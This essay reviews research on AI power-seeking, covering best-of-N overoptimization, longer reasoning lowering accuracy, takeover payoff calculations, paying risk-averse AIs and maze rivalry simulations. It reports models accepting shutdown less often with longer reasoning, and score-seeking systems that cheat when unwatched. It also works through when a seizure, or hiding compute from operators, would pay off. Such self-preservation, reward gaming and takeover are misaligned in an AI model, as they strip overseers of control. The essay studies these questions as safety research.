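| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 25 | 97% |
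| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The language model is equally good in every row. The first few samples help because they are likely to include a right answer, but a long search is also likely to find one of the rare wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly. With a perfect scorer, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, more samples could only help.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that searching through more answers can lead to a worse choice. Best-of-N generates N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The paper measures the reward model by its average squared error over the answers that the language model typically gives. Rare mistakes hardly affect this average, but a large search will find them. Best-of-N can perform as well as any method if N is well chosen and the language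 model gives good answers often enough, but it can get worse once N passes a critical threshold. In experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased.

They also describe a more cautious method, which limits how far the search can favour answers that the language model would rarely give. They prove that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows, and it didn't in their GSM8K tests. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K. Lowering the scores of answers unlike those on which the reward model is reliable kept accuracy improving as N increased. In both cases, increasing N no longer reduced performance because the designers had added a safeguard against unreliable scores.

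### Experiments with longer reasoning

A language model can also use extra compute to reason for longer before it answers. This often helps a great deal, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming depends on it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one task, they tell the model that you have an apple and an orange, include up to five irrelevant statements about things like probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have, which is always two.

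They asked nine models 2,500 questions of this kind and compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they asked the model for a specified amount of reasoning. In the *natural* setup, they didn't specify an amount, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. Its accuracy fell both in the controlled setup, where the researchers chose how much reasoning to ask for, and in the natural setup, where they did not. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural setup. This larger drop is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that has already made a mistake may reason for longer as a result. The controlled setup largely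 avoids this problem.

Other results were mixed. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80% in the controlled setup, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. On a set of logic puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as it reasoned longer. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

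In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this. This suggests that the model went wrong because it thought of more possible reasons for a grade and, without the examples, had no data to check them against.

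Longer reasoning sometimes changed models' stated preferences too. One set of multiple-choice questions asked about being switched off, for example because the developers had built a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers accepting this fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71–72% for R1. Multiple-choice answers are limited evidence, and most of the safety tests showed no clear trend. But the results are relevant to the inclusion proof, which assumes that all options are compared by one fixed standard. If longer reasoning changes an agent's goals, extra compute may lead it to serve its original goals less well.

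In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) asked whether models reach the right answer and then abandon it. They interrupted the models' written reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open model Qwen3 scored 37.0% with no reasoning and 55.8% with its usual amount. It would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped each time at the first step where its answer was correct. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the three figures were 25.0%, 58.3% and 91.7%, though the competition has only 30 problems.

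The highest figures overstate what better stopping could achieve, because choosing those stopping points requires knowing the right answer. They also count lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that made five independent blind guesses would be right at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues answer that models lost a correct answer more often on questions without answer options (24% of the questions they had solved at some point) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), while lucky guessing would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. But the two groups contain different questions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap on GPQA is due to luck.

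Even so, Qwen3 scored nearly 19 points higher on GPQA with its usual amount of reasoning than with none, despite any loss from reasoning too long.

### Leaving surplus compute unused

An agent doesn't have to use all the compute it has. It could stop where it would have stopped with a smaller budget and do as well as before, apart from the cost of the idle hardware. But an agent that always does this gains nothing from the extra compute. To gain, it has to continue past that point at least sometimes, and it may then go too far.

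In the best-of-N example, a system that used to draw 10 samples and can now draw 1,000 could keep drawing 10 and stay at 88% accuracy. It would do better to draw about 25. But it can't tell this from its own scores, because the highest score it has found rises or stays level even while its accuracy drops. Discarding the later results doesn't help unless it can tell that they are worse, and if it could, it wouldn't have chosen them in the first place.

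Russell and Subramanian's notion of bounded optimality makes it possible to say exactly what survives of the inclusion proof. Let L_M be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(ℓ) the expected utility of running program ℓ in a given environment. If a faster machine M′ can reproduce the behaviour of every program on M, by pausing where necessary, then

$$\max_{\ell \in L_{M'}} V(\ell) \;\ge\; \max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell).$$

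The best program for the faster machine is at least as good as the best program for the slower one. But a particular program may do worse on the faster machine, for example if it reasons until its time is up. Someone then has to find a better program to benefit from the extra speed.

The inequality also assumes that the environment, including the other agents in it, stays the same. Russell and Subramanian mention a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power always defect in equilibrium. If both players have small enough memories, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Both players could therefore do worse if both had more computing resources.

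Developers can learn where to stop by testing a system on problems whose answers they know, for example by trying several values of N and keeping the one that works best. This works as long as new problems resemble the test problems.

Simple rules for stopping are less reliable. Caldarella and colleagues tried one on models that reason about images, stopping each model once its provisional answer had stayed the same for five steps. The average length of the reasoning fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps lowered accuracy to 63.2%. On average, the later steps corrected slightly more answers than they spoiled. A model trained to decide whether a question needed reasoning did better. It used 11.2 steps on average and scored 66.3%, compared with 23.4 steps and 66.6% for a model trained to reason at length.

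Training can also change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied language models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, performance fell sharply as reasoning grew longer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, performance fluctuated and showed no clear benefit from more reasoning. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, reached with only 35 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

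## What extra options are worth and what they cost to get

An agent that can make good use of extra compute still has to acquire it. Gallow points out that even a useful resource may not be worth pursuing. That depends on whether the agent would gain more than it would lose by pursuing it.

### A seizure that succeeds 98% of the time

Suppose an AI system could try to seize a large stock of resources. The attempt succeeds 98% of the time, and the system then has a 99.9% chance of achieving its goal. If the attempt fails, the system's operators shut it down and it has no chance. Trying therefore gives the system a 0.98 × 0.999, or about 97.9%, chance of achieving its goal.

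| Chance without trying | Chance if it tries | Change in percentage points | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.9% | −1.1 | 99.1% |
| 90% | 97.9% | +7.9 | 90.1% |
| 50% | 97.9% | +47.9 | 50.1% |
| 10% | 97.9% | +87.9 | 10.0% |

A system that already has a 99% chance of achieving its goal lowers that chance by trying to get more resources. Success would raise it only to 99.9%, and the 2% risk of losing everything outweighs that gain. A system that starts with a 50% chance would almost double it by making the same attempt. The inclusion proof still holds for the first system, which would be better off with the resources than without them.

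In general, an agent should try if

$$p\,V_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}} > V_{\text{now}},$$

where p is the probability of success and V_now is the value of the best thing it could do instead. When failure is worth nothing, p has to exceed V_now divided by V_success, which gives the last column of the table.

Delay lowers the left-hand side. If the seizure takes a year and the system discounts later results by 10% a year, 97.9% is worth only 89.0% to it today, so a system with a 90% chance of achieving its goal now would no longer attempt the seizure. A deadline can also rule out the attempt. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where hacking into extra compute might help in principle but there may not be time.

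Effort and lost opportunities count too. Levinstein and Rushing describe a great mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million, but might not give up a large part of her life to earn it. In his earlier post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with his family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let him check the paperclip more thoroughly, but he would first have to spend a month away from home, so he doesn't do it.

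### Options held in reserve

These examples treat an agent's chances as known, but plans also go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so a spare resource can be valuable even if the agent never expects to use it. Spares help most in long plans. If a plan has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works only 37% of the time. With one spare attempt at each step, the plan works 99% of the time. A second spare adds less than one percentage point. This assumes that failures are independent, but a power cut that stopped the first attempt might also stop the spares.

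Levinstein and Rushing think this kind of insurance is the best reason to expect capable agents to seek power. They call it *goal robust power* and contrast it with *resource control power*, which is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions. An agent has a third kind, *goal agnostic power*, if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still think it likely to achieve that goal.

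A chess player who takes control of the centre gains goal robust power. She doesn't yet know how she will win, but she is better placed whatever her opponent does. Similarly, a computer science degree protects someone who wants a job in technology against surprises, such as one employer going bankrupt. Levinstein and Rushing say seeking this kind of power is generally rational when the goal is distant, although a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success can be an exception.

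Goal-agnostic power is useful mainly for forecasting. Survival scores high because nearly every goal needs it. Money scores lower, and being President of the United States scores lower still. But these scores depend on the observer's guesses about the agent's goal, and the agent has no reason to care about those guesses.

An AI system can have goal-robust power without much control over what people need. Suppose its goal is to calculate digits of π for as long as possible. It could seize the chip factories, but it might do better to make sure there is an economy that can build factories, improve designs and recover from disasters. A system with no physical body might also benefit from having people to trade with.

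Levinstein and Rushing also describe cases in which a system could have reason to seek power dangerously. It might see humanity, or a rival AI that humanity could build, as a threat to its survival, or it might need large amounts of a material that people need too. The π example also depends on how reliable the system thinks people are, since the people running the economy could switch it off. Levinstein and Rushing therefore recommend agnosticism about dangerous power-seeking until we know more about the goal and the ways to achieve it robustly.

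### Goals that are easy to satisfy

A *satiable* goal is one that an agent can meet fully, or almost fully, with limited resources, such as fetching a cup of coffee or making one paperclip. Like the system at 99%, an agent with such a goal will often have little to gain and a lot to lose.

The usual reply is that the agent can never be completely certain it has succeeded. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips. In a similar case, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking its work. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that this takeover would have to be nearly free of risk, because even a 1% chance that people would shut down the AI and destroy its paperclip makes the plan look much worse.

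If the AI is 99.99% sure that its paperclip exists, and a successful takeover would raise this to 99.9999%, success gains it less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If failure means losing the paperclip, the takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of failing is below about 1 in 10,000. Residual doubt gives the AI some reason to want more resources, but they can't be worth more to it than removing that doubt entirely. Carlsmith parodies the slogan that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead as "can't fetch the coffee if you're not god emperor", which mocks the idea that a simple task requires total power.

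The second reply is that many goals have no upper limit. If an agent values every paperclip equally, what it has now may be a tiny fraction of what it could have. If such an agent controls a billionth of the resources within reach, it would do better, on average, to stake all it has on a one-in-a-million chance of getting everything, because its expected holdings would rise a thousandfold.

It may be hard to tell which kind of goal a system has. Carlsmith notes that a system trained to be harmless might come to interpret harmlessness as minimising harm even in the distant future. There might always be more harm to prevent, even though that goal sounds modest.

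### Agents content with "good enough"

One could instead change how the agent chooses, for example by making it a *satisficer*, which settles for a plan that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems about retargetable agents still cover some satisficers, even though a satisficer seems to have no reason to gather resources once it has such a plan.

Their small Pac-Man example shows why. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to two fruits and a deadly ghost. Suppose the player picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 5. In two of the six cases the ghost is worth 0, so he never picks it. In the other four he picks it half the time. Over all six cases he picks the ghost one third of the time and a fruit two thirds of the time, the same as if he always took the best outcome.

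Accepting any good-enough outcome doesn't remove the agent's tendency to seek power, because the agent is still choosing among final outcomes, and survival leads to more of them. If most acceptable outcomes require gaining power first, an agent that picks an acceptable outcome at random will usually seek power.

A satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, can be more dangerous than a maximiser, which picks the best plan. Suppose the system has a 99% chance of achieving its goal without seizing resources and a 97.9% chance if it seizes them. A maximiser would leave the resources alone, but a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance might take them.

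A satisficer that considers plans one at a time, as Simon's does, and starts with ordinary ways of doing its task would probably stop before it reached any plan for seizing resources. Turner and Tadepalli's argument applies when the system chooses among a wide range of final outcomes without favouring familiar ones.

### Paying systems that dislike risk

Two recent proposals are meant to make cooperation more attractive relative to rebellion. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026) suggest training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would pay it for its work, and it would lose the payments if it rebelled.

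Payment would be ruinous with a system that valued every unit of resources equally. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to promise it more than half the universe, even if it was sure they would pay. But suppose the system values wealth of w dollars at

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

The system's utility from x dollars, u(x), rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. If the system has a 50% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × u(x), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393 (Thornley and MacAskill give about $394). For a system that discounts future payments by 10% a year, that sum is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

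The deal works because the system's utility has a ceiling. That ceiling also limits how much a larger payment can achieve, so the system's trust in the promise matters much more than the size of the offer. If the chance of a successful takeover rises to 52% while trust in the promise stays at 51%, no sum is large enough. If a takeover would succeed 98% of the time but the system is 99% sure of being paid, about $460 is enough.

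Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method fails for a system almost certain to succeed. They hope to use it on earlier systems, which would have to consider that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test. Developers could pay these systems to reveal any unwanted goals and to do research on making later systems safe.

Too much risk aversion can also lead a system to steal. Suppose the system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the utility function above, it cooperates. A system ten times as risk-averse, with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.01, would steal the $10.

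The proposal guards against instrumental convergence but also relies on it, because money can motivate a system with unknown goals only if money helps with those goals. For the same reason, the proposal calls for payment in real resources rather than points, even though points would cost nothing. A system could be cautious about points and still be willing to gamble everything for paperclips.

One worry is that the payments would help the system rebel. One reply is that such small sums would add little to the power it already had from its work. On this view, the payments are like a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals, which don't help them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to.

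A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objected that risk-averse systems might rebel only once nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning that a failed rebellion provides. The reply was that a system paid to reveal its goals gives a similar warning without the damage. A LessWrong commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* expected such evidence to be much less compelling than catching a system in the act, but still preferred risk-averse systems overall. That preference seems right, since the alternative is to let dangerous systems attempt takeovers and hope that they fail.

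On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* asked whether paying systems to confess would encourage them to acquire bad goals, much as people might join a banned party to be paid for leaving it. The reply was that developers would pay first, giving the system, say, $1,000 to spend as it likes, and would then learn what it wants from what it buys.

Training may be the hardest part. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, which studies the problem in the small open model Qwen3-8B, notes that only low-stakes gambles are practical for developers to train on. The caution a system learns from these has to carry over to a choice with astronomically high stakes.

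### Giving systems what they want when it's cheap

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from preferences that an AI system may already have. For example, training might leave a system with a preference for a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it that score at almost no expense, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control.

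The post compares a system that seeks high scores to a hungry dog, which works hard for food while the trainer is watching but may look for spilled food when the trainer isn't. Developers would most like help with safety research that they can't easily check, and this is where such a system is most likely to cheat. A system that already has its score might do the work properly.

The post describes a system that would not give up a guaranteed top score for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of no score. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded about 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep rewarding it. If a takeover would succeed 98% of the time, the system would hold back only if it were about 99% sure of that reward.

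The post describes three ways this could fail. The system might also have ambitious goals that nobody can satisfy with few resources. If 90% of its motivation is for scores and 10% is for power, then once the first part is satisfied, the system would be mainly driven by the second, though it would still be motivated to avoid losing its scores. It might be very confident, rightly or wrongly, that it can take over. Or it might not trust its developers, who control most of what it sees.

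Developers would also have to find out what the system wants. In two trials of the post's procedure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences, although in one it reluctantly chose between the options. A satisfied system might become lazy and, for example, give up on a program that has failed its tests several times.

### The attraction of near-absolute power

Both proposals become less reliable as a takeover becomes more likely to succeed. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what a system wants. He defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position.

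This is true of both easily pleased and hard-to-please agents, but they would risk different amounts for absolute power. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the hard-to-please agent could get at most 3/5 from the available positions, so it would accept up to a 40% risk of getting nothing for a chance at absolute power. The easily pleased agent could already get 1, so it would accept no risk.

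Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in its expected utility. He expects most agents with a good chance of getting such power to be tempted, unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict much less in a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people have limited control and ambition can rule out a quiet private life.

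He leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it worse off. In a simple case, an agent that does nothing faces three outcomes with equal probability, while a bid for absolute power brings the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, doing nothing is worth (1 + m)/3 and bidding is worth p, the chance of success. Every such agent bids when p is above two thirds, and none does when p is below one third. At p = 1/2, an agent bids only if m is below 1/2, which is true of half of agents if utilities are independent uniform draws.

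Better prospects without power would raise these thresholds, as they did for the system at 99%. But Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### When a takeover would be rational

Carlsmith provides a framework for comparing a system's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power that people don't want it to have, with its best alternative. He illustrates it with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. With made-up utilities, the four factors besides the chance of success are:

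- *Satisfaction.* Keeping her job is worth 0.6.
- *Ambition.* Having the money and living on the run is worth 0.9.
- *Inhibition.* She dislikes lying and stealing, which takes 0.2 off a successful theft.
- *Failure aversion.* A failed attempt is worth only 0.1.

The theft is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 83%. A raise, a stronger conscience or a better security system would each make theft less likely, and none of them has to be perfect. Carlsmith thinks AI safety work focuses too much on the extremes, where people can either trust a system with any amount of power or stop it however bad its motives are.

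If she were certain to succeed, failure aversion would no longer matter and theft would be worth 0.7. If she also had so many ways to get the money that one of them didn't trouble her conscience, it would be worth 0.9. Her choice would then depend only on whether she preferred the money to her job. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI similarly assume a system that could take over very easily by many different methods, so even a slight preference for the result is enough to motivate takeover.

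He thinks that without that assumption, it is much harder to get from "power would be useful" to "the system will try to take over". In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he admits that his 2021 report somewhat neglected these trade-offs. He also notes that the kind of takeover a system can achieve matters. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want it if they could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

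In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile. A system that wanted paperclips could sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of them. It should trade if seizing the world would leave it with even one paperclip fewer. Another commenter expects AI systems to place almost no value on such alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. But a system can benefit from trade without sharing our values, as Barnett's does when it trades only to get paperclips. Whether it should trade depends on how much it could get that way compared with taking everything, and on how quickly its wants are satisfied.

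Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if AI capabilities rose very fast, the first superintelligent system would be able to take over easily. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because the system would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AI systems, and people could use some of them to restrain it.

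## How other agents change the value of extra resources

An agent's rivals, operators and trading partners can often see what resources it has and may act differently as a result. Their reactions can leave the agent worse off for having a resource, or make the resource worth having even if the agent never uses it.

### An option that invites a rival

Suppose a firm has a town's market to itself and earns 2 a year, while a rival considers entering. The firm's factory can make only one product in one quantity, so if the rival entered, the firm would have to fight a price war. The firm would then earn 0 and the rival would lose 1, so the rival stays out and the firm keeps earning 2.

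Now suppose the firm acquires adaptable machinery. If the rival enters, the firm can accommodate it by switching part of its production to another product.

| What happens | Firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, firm fights | 0 | −1 |
| Rival enters, firm accommodates | 1 | 1 |

Once the rival is in the market, the firm earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. The rival can work this out in advance, so it enters, and the firm earns 1. The firm would have paid up to 1 a year not to have the new option. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) makes the general point that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up options if its opponent can see it do so.

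The proof that extra resources never hurt works only if the old options still lead to the same outcomes. The firm can still plan to fight if the rival enters. When fighting was its only option, this plan kept the rival out and earned the firm 2. Now the rival doesn't expect the firm to follow through, so it enters, and the plan leads to a price war that earns the firm 0. If we identify options by their outcomes, the firm has lost a better option than the one it gained.

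A different resource would have the opposite effect. Suppose the firm also buys a stock of cheap raw material that would raise its earnings in a price war from 0 to 1.5. The firm would then do better by fighting than by accommodating, so the rival stays out again, and the firm earns 2 without using the stock. A visible resource can therefore help or harm its owner, depending on what it leads others to expect.

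Others may also react to the resource itself with the resentment and competition that Gallow mentions, even if they don't expect the agent to use its extra options against them.

### Hiding an option or giving it up

The firm loses nothing from its machinery if the rival doesn't know about it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability q that the firm can accommodate it. By entering, it expects to earn

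$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1,$$

so it stays out as long as q is below one half. The firm then earns 2 with or without the machinery.

Hiding the machinery works only if the rival doesn't guess that it exists. If most firms have such machinery, the rival will assume that this one does too. And if firms without it can prove this by opening their factories to visitors, rivals will suspect that a firm that refuses visitors has it. An AI system would have similar trouble hiding extra compute from operators who monitor its hardware.

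The firm could also bind itself to fight by signing a contract to pay a third party 1.5 if it ever accommodates a rival. Accommodating would then leave it with −0.5, less than the 0 it would get from fighting. The rival would stay out, so the firm would never have to pay.

This works only if the firm signs before the rival decides and the rival knows about the contract. The contract also has to be hard to cancel. Otherwise, if the rival entered, the firm could offer the third party 0.5 to cancel it, then accommodate the rival and keep 0.5. Both parties to the contract would be better off than if the firm fought, so a rival that foresees this will enter.

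Free disposal means that an agent can leave a resource unused without any disadvantage. This is therefore a stronger assumption when other agents are watching. To undo the harm, the firm has to convince its rival that it won't use the machinery, not just decide against using it.

Gallow considers an agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast. He shows how valuable this ability can be with an example of an agent that wants only paperclips. People who never make mistakes have studied the agent's program. Yesterday they gave it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would hand one back at the end, and none otherwise. Before the end, they will tell the agent their prediction unless it gives them 90 paperclips not to.

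Gallow assumes that the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If the agent hears the prediction, it has no reason to hand back a paperclip, because it already knows whether it received the 100. The predictors will have foreseen this, so it ends up with nothing. If it doesn't hear the prediction, handing back a paperclip is a sign that it received the 100, so it hands one back and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips. An agent that expects to choose this way later will therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid information it could have had without giving up any.

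If the agent could bind itself at the start to hand back a paperclip, it could keep the 90 and end up with 99. An AI system that can rewrite its own program might be able to bind itself more tightly than a firm can. But the commitment would influence other agents only if they could inspect the new program or predict what it would do.

### When one agent's power leaves less for others

So far the question has been whether extra options help the agent that has them. In the argument for catastrophe, the step Thorstad calls Disempowerment also requires AI systems to gain at people's expense.

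Tarsney points out that one agent's having power, as he defines it, doesn't always leave less for others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each can therefore bring about any possible order, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time.

The friends have power because they defer to one another, not because they share tastes. Suppose one friend becomes stubborn but still wants mushrooms and peppers. The others will get the pizza they want, but they could no longer get olives if they changed their minds. An AI system that shared people's goals but never deferred to them would likewise leave them satisfied but without power. A very capable system that always deferred to them could preserve or even increase their power.

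Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because an agent can get the outcome it wants only if others lack the power to prevent it. An agent that seeks power in these circumstances will therefore also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves the exact conditions to future work.

Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, looked for a way to formalise the intuition that advanced agents will fight over resources. A natural place to start is a *constant-sum game*, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, c, so that any gain for one player is a loss for the others. Define a player's power as the highest payoff it could get by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If s is the list of strategies the players are using, and uᵢ is player i's payoff, then

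$$\sum_i \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_i u_i(s) = c.$$

The left-hand side adds up the players' power. The sum can't be less than c, because each player could at least keep its present strategy and payoff. It equals c only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy.

Suppose two people share one pizza, and each takes half but would let the other have all of it. Each could get the whole pizza, so each has power 1 and their power adds up to 2, even though there is only one pizza. If both instead grab as much as they can and end up with half each, each has power 1/2 and the total is 1. Power in a constant-sum game is therefore fully rivalrous only when everyone is already doing as well as they can against everyone else. If one player isn't using all its opportunities, the other can gain power without taking any from it.

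People and AI systems are not usually in a constant-sum game, since both could benefit from a new source of energy, for example. Conflicting aims also matter less when there is enough for everyone. If a power station produces 100 units of electricity and people need 60, an AI system that needs 30 can have them without leaving anyone short, but a system that always wants more can't get all it wants without taking electricity that people need.

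### Two agents in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tried to measure this kind of rivalry with a simulation in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022). Two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, move around a maze with 31 cells. Each has a random goal, which assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions. The two goals are statistically independent, so you can't predict one from the other.

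Harris and Suo first have the human learn the best policy for each of many goals while the AI moves at random. They then hold the human's policies fixed and let the AI learn the best response to each. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. Harris and Suo adapt Turner and colleagues' measure of power to two agents by averaging over both agents' goals.

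They then calculated how the two agents' power was correlated across all pairs of positions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same positions were good for both agents, and −1 that whatever was good for one was bad for the other. They tested short-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.1, and far-sighted ones, with a discount rate of 0.99. In some runs, the agents could occupy the same cell and pass through each other. In others they could not, so one could block the other's way. Harris and Suo report these correlations:

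| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, so the two agents tended to do well in different situations even though their goals were unrelated. For example, when short-sighted agents could share a cell, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it could move in more directions.

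When agents could block each other, short-sighted agents both lost power by standing side by side. This gave them a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation became less negative. A far-sighted AI, however, had the most power when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap them by blocking the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

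When the agents could share a cell, the AI's power was about the same wherever the human stood, but the human did worse when the AI was well placed. The negative correlations therefore don't show that the AI usually gained by weakening the human. The human's bad position most clearly helped the AI when the AI was far-sighted and could block the corridor.

The results also depend on what the goals are about. Each agent's rewards depend on where both agents are, so the AI's moves change which cells the human wants to be in. If each agent cared only about its own position, and they could pass through each other, each agent's power would depend only on its own cell. The correlation over all 961 pairs of positions would then be exactly zero. The simulation therefore models agents with unrelated goals for the same things, which is close to the situation in which Tarsney expects rivalry. It doesn't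 show that agents with unrelated goals for different things would come into conflict.

The human also can't adapt. It learned its policies while the AI was moving at random and keeps them when the AI starts to exploit them. Harris and Suo note that the AI's initial behaviour affected their early results fairly strongly, but they report results for only one kind. In their summary of the project, they call the results direct evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings they examined, but say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

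More closely aligned goals reduced the conflict, and agents with identical goals had identical power everywhere. In a smaller, nine-cell grid, the correlation between the agents' power was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated, and it reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. When the goals were identical, the human had slightly more power with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than with their positions reversed (0.914). Harris and Suo suggest that the human could trust the AI to look after the human's interests better than the human could.

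They went on to release their software as an open-source toolchain called POWERplay, so that other researchers could test different environments and assumptions.

### Trading or taking

An AI system whose aims conflict with people's might still do better by trading with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who both argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because they would benefit from cooperation and trade.

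Hall appealed to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or write 100 reports, while a person can make 1 part or write 10 reports. If the person spends an hour writing 10 reports and trades them for 5 parts, she gets 5 parts instead of the 1 she could have made. The AI gives up 5 parts, but it can make 10 in the time it would have needed to write the reports itself.

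But this assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose the land and energy that support the person for that hour would let the AI make 20 more parts. The AI gains 5 parts by trading with her, so it would do better to take the land and energy, unless taking them led to losses of more than 15 parts.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model predicts that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more from trading than from taking resources by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser may be right about a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But they think a machine with a decisive advantage would readily take people's resources, for example by building robotic laboratories all over the biosphere, unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

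They find it implausible that the Earth would not be worth stripping. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter store an average of about 10⁸ joules per square metre, roughly ten days' worth of sunlight. These figures measure how much energy an AI could take, but not how much it would lose by taking it, which depends partly on how people respond.

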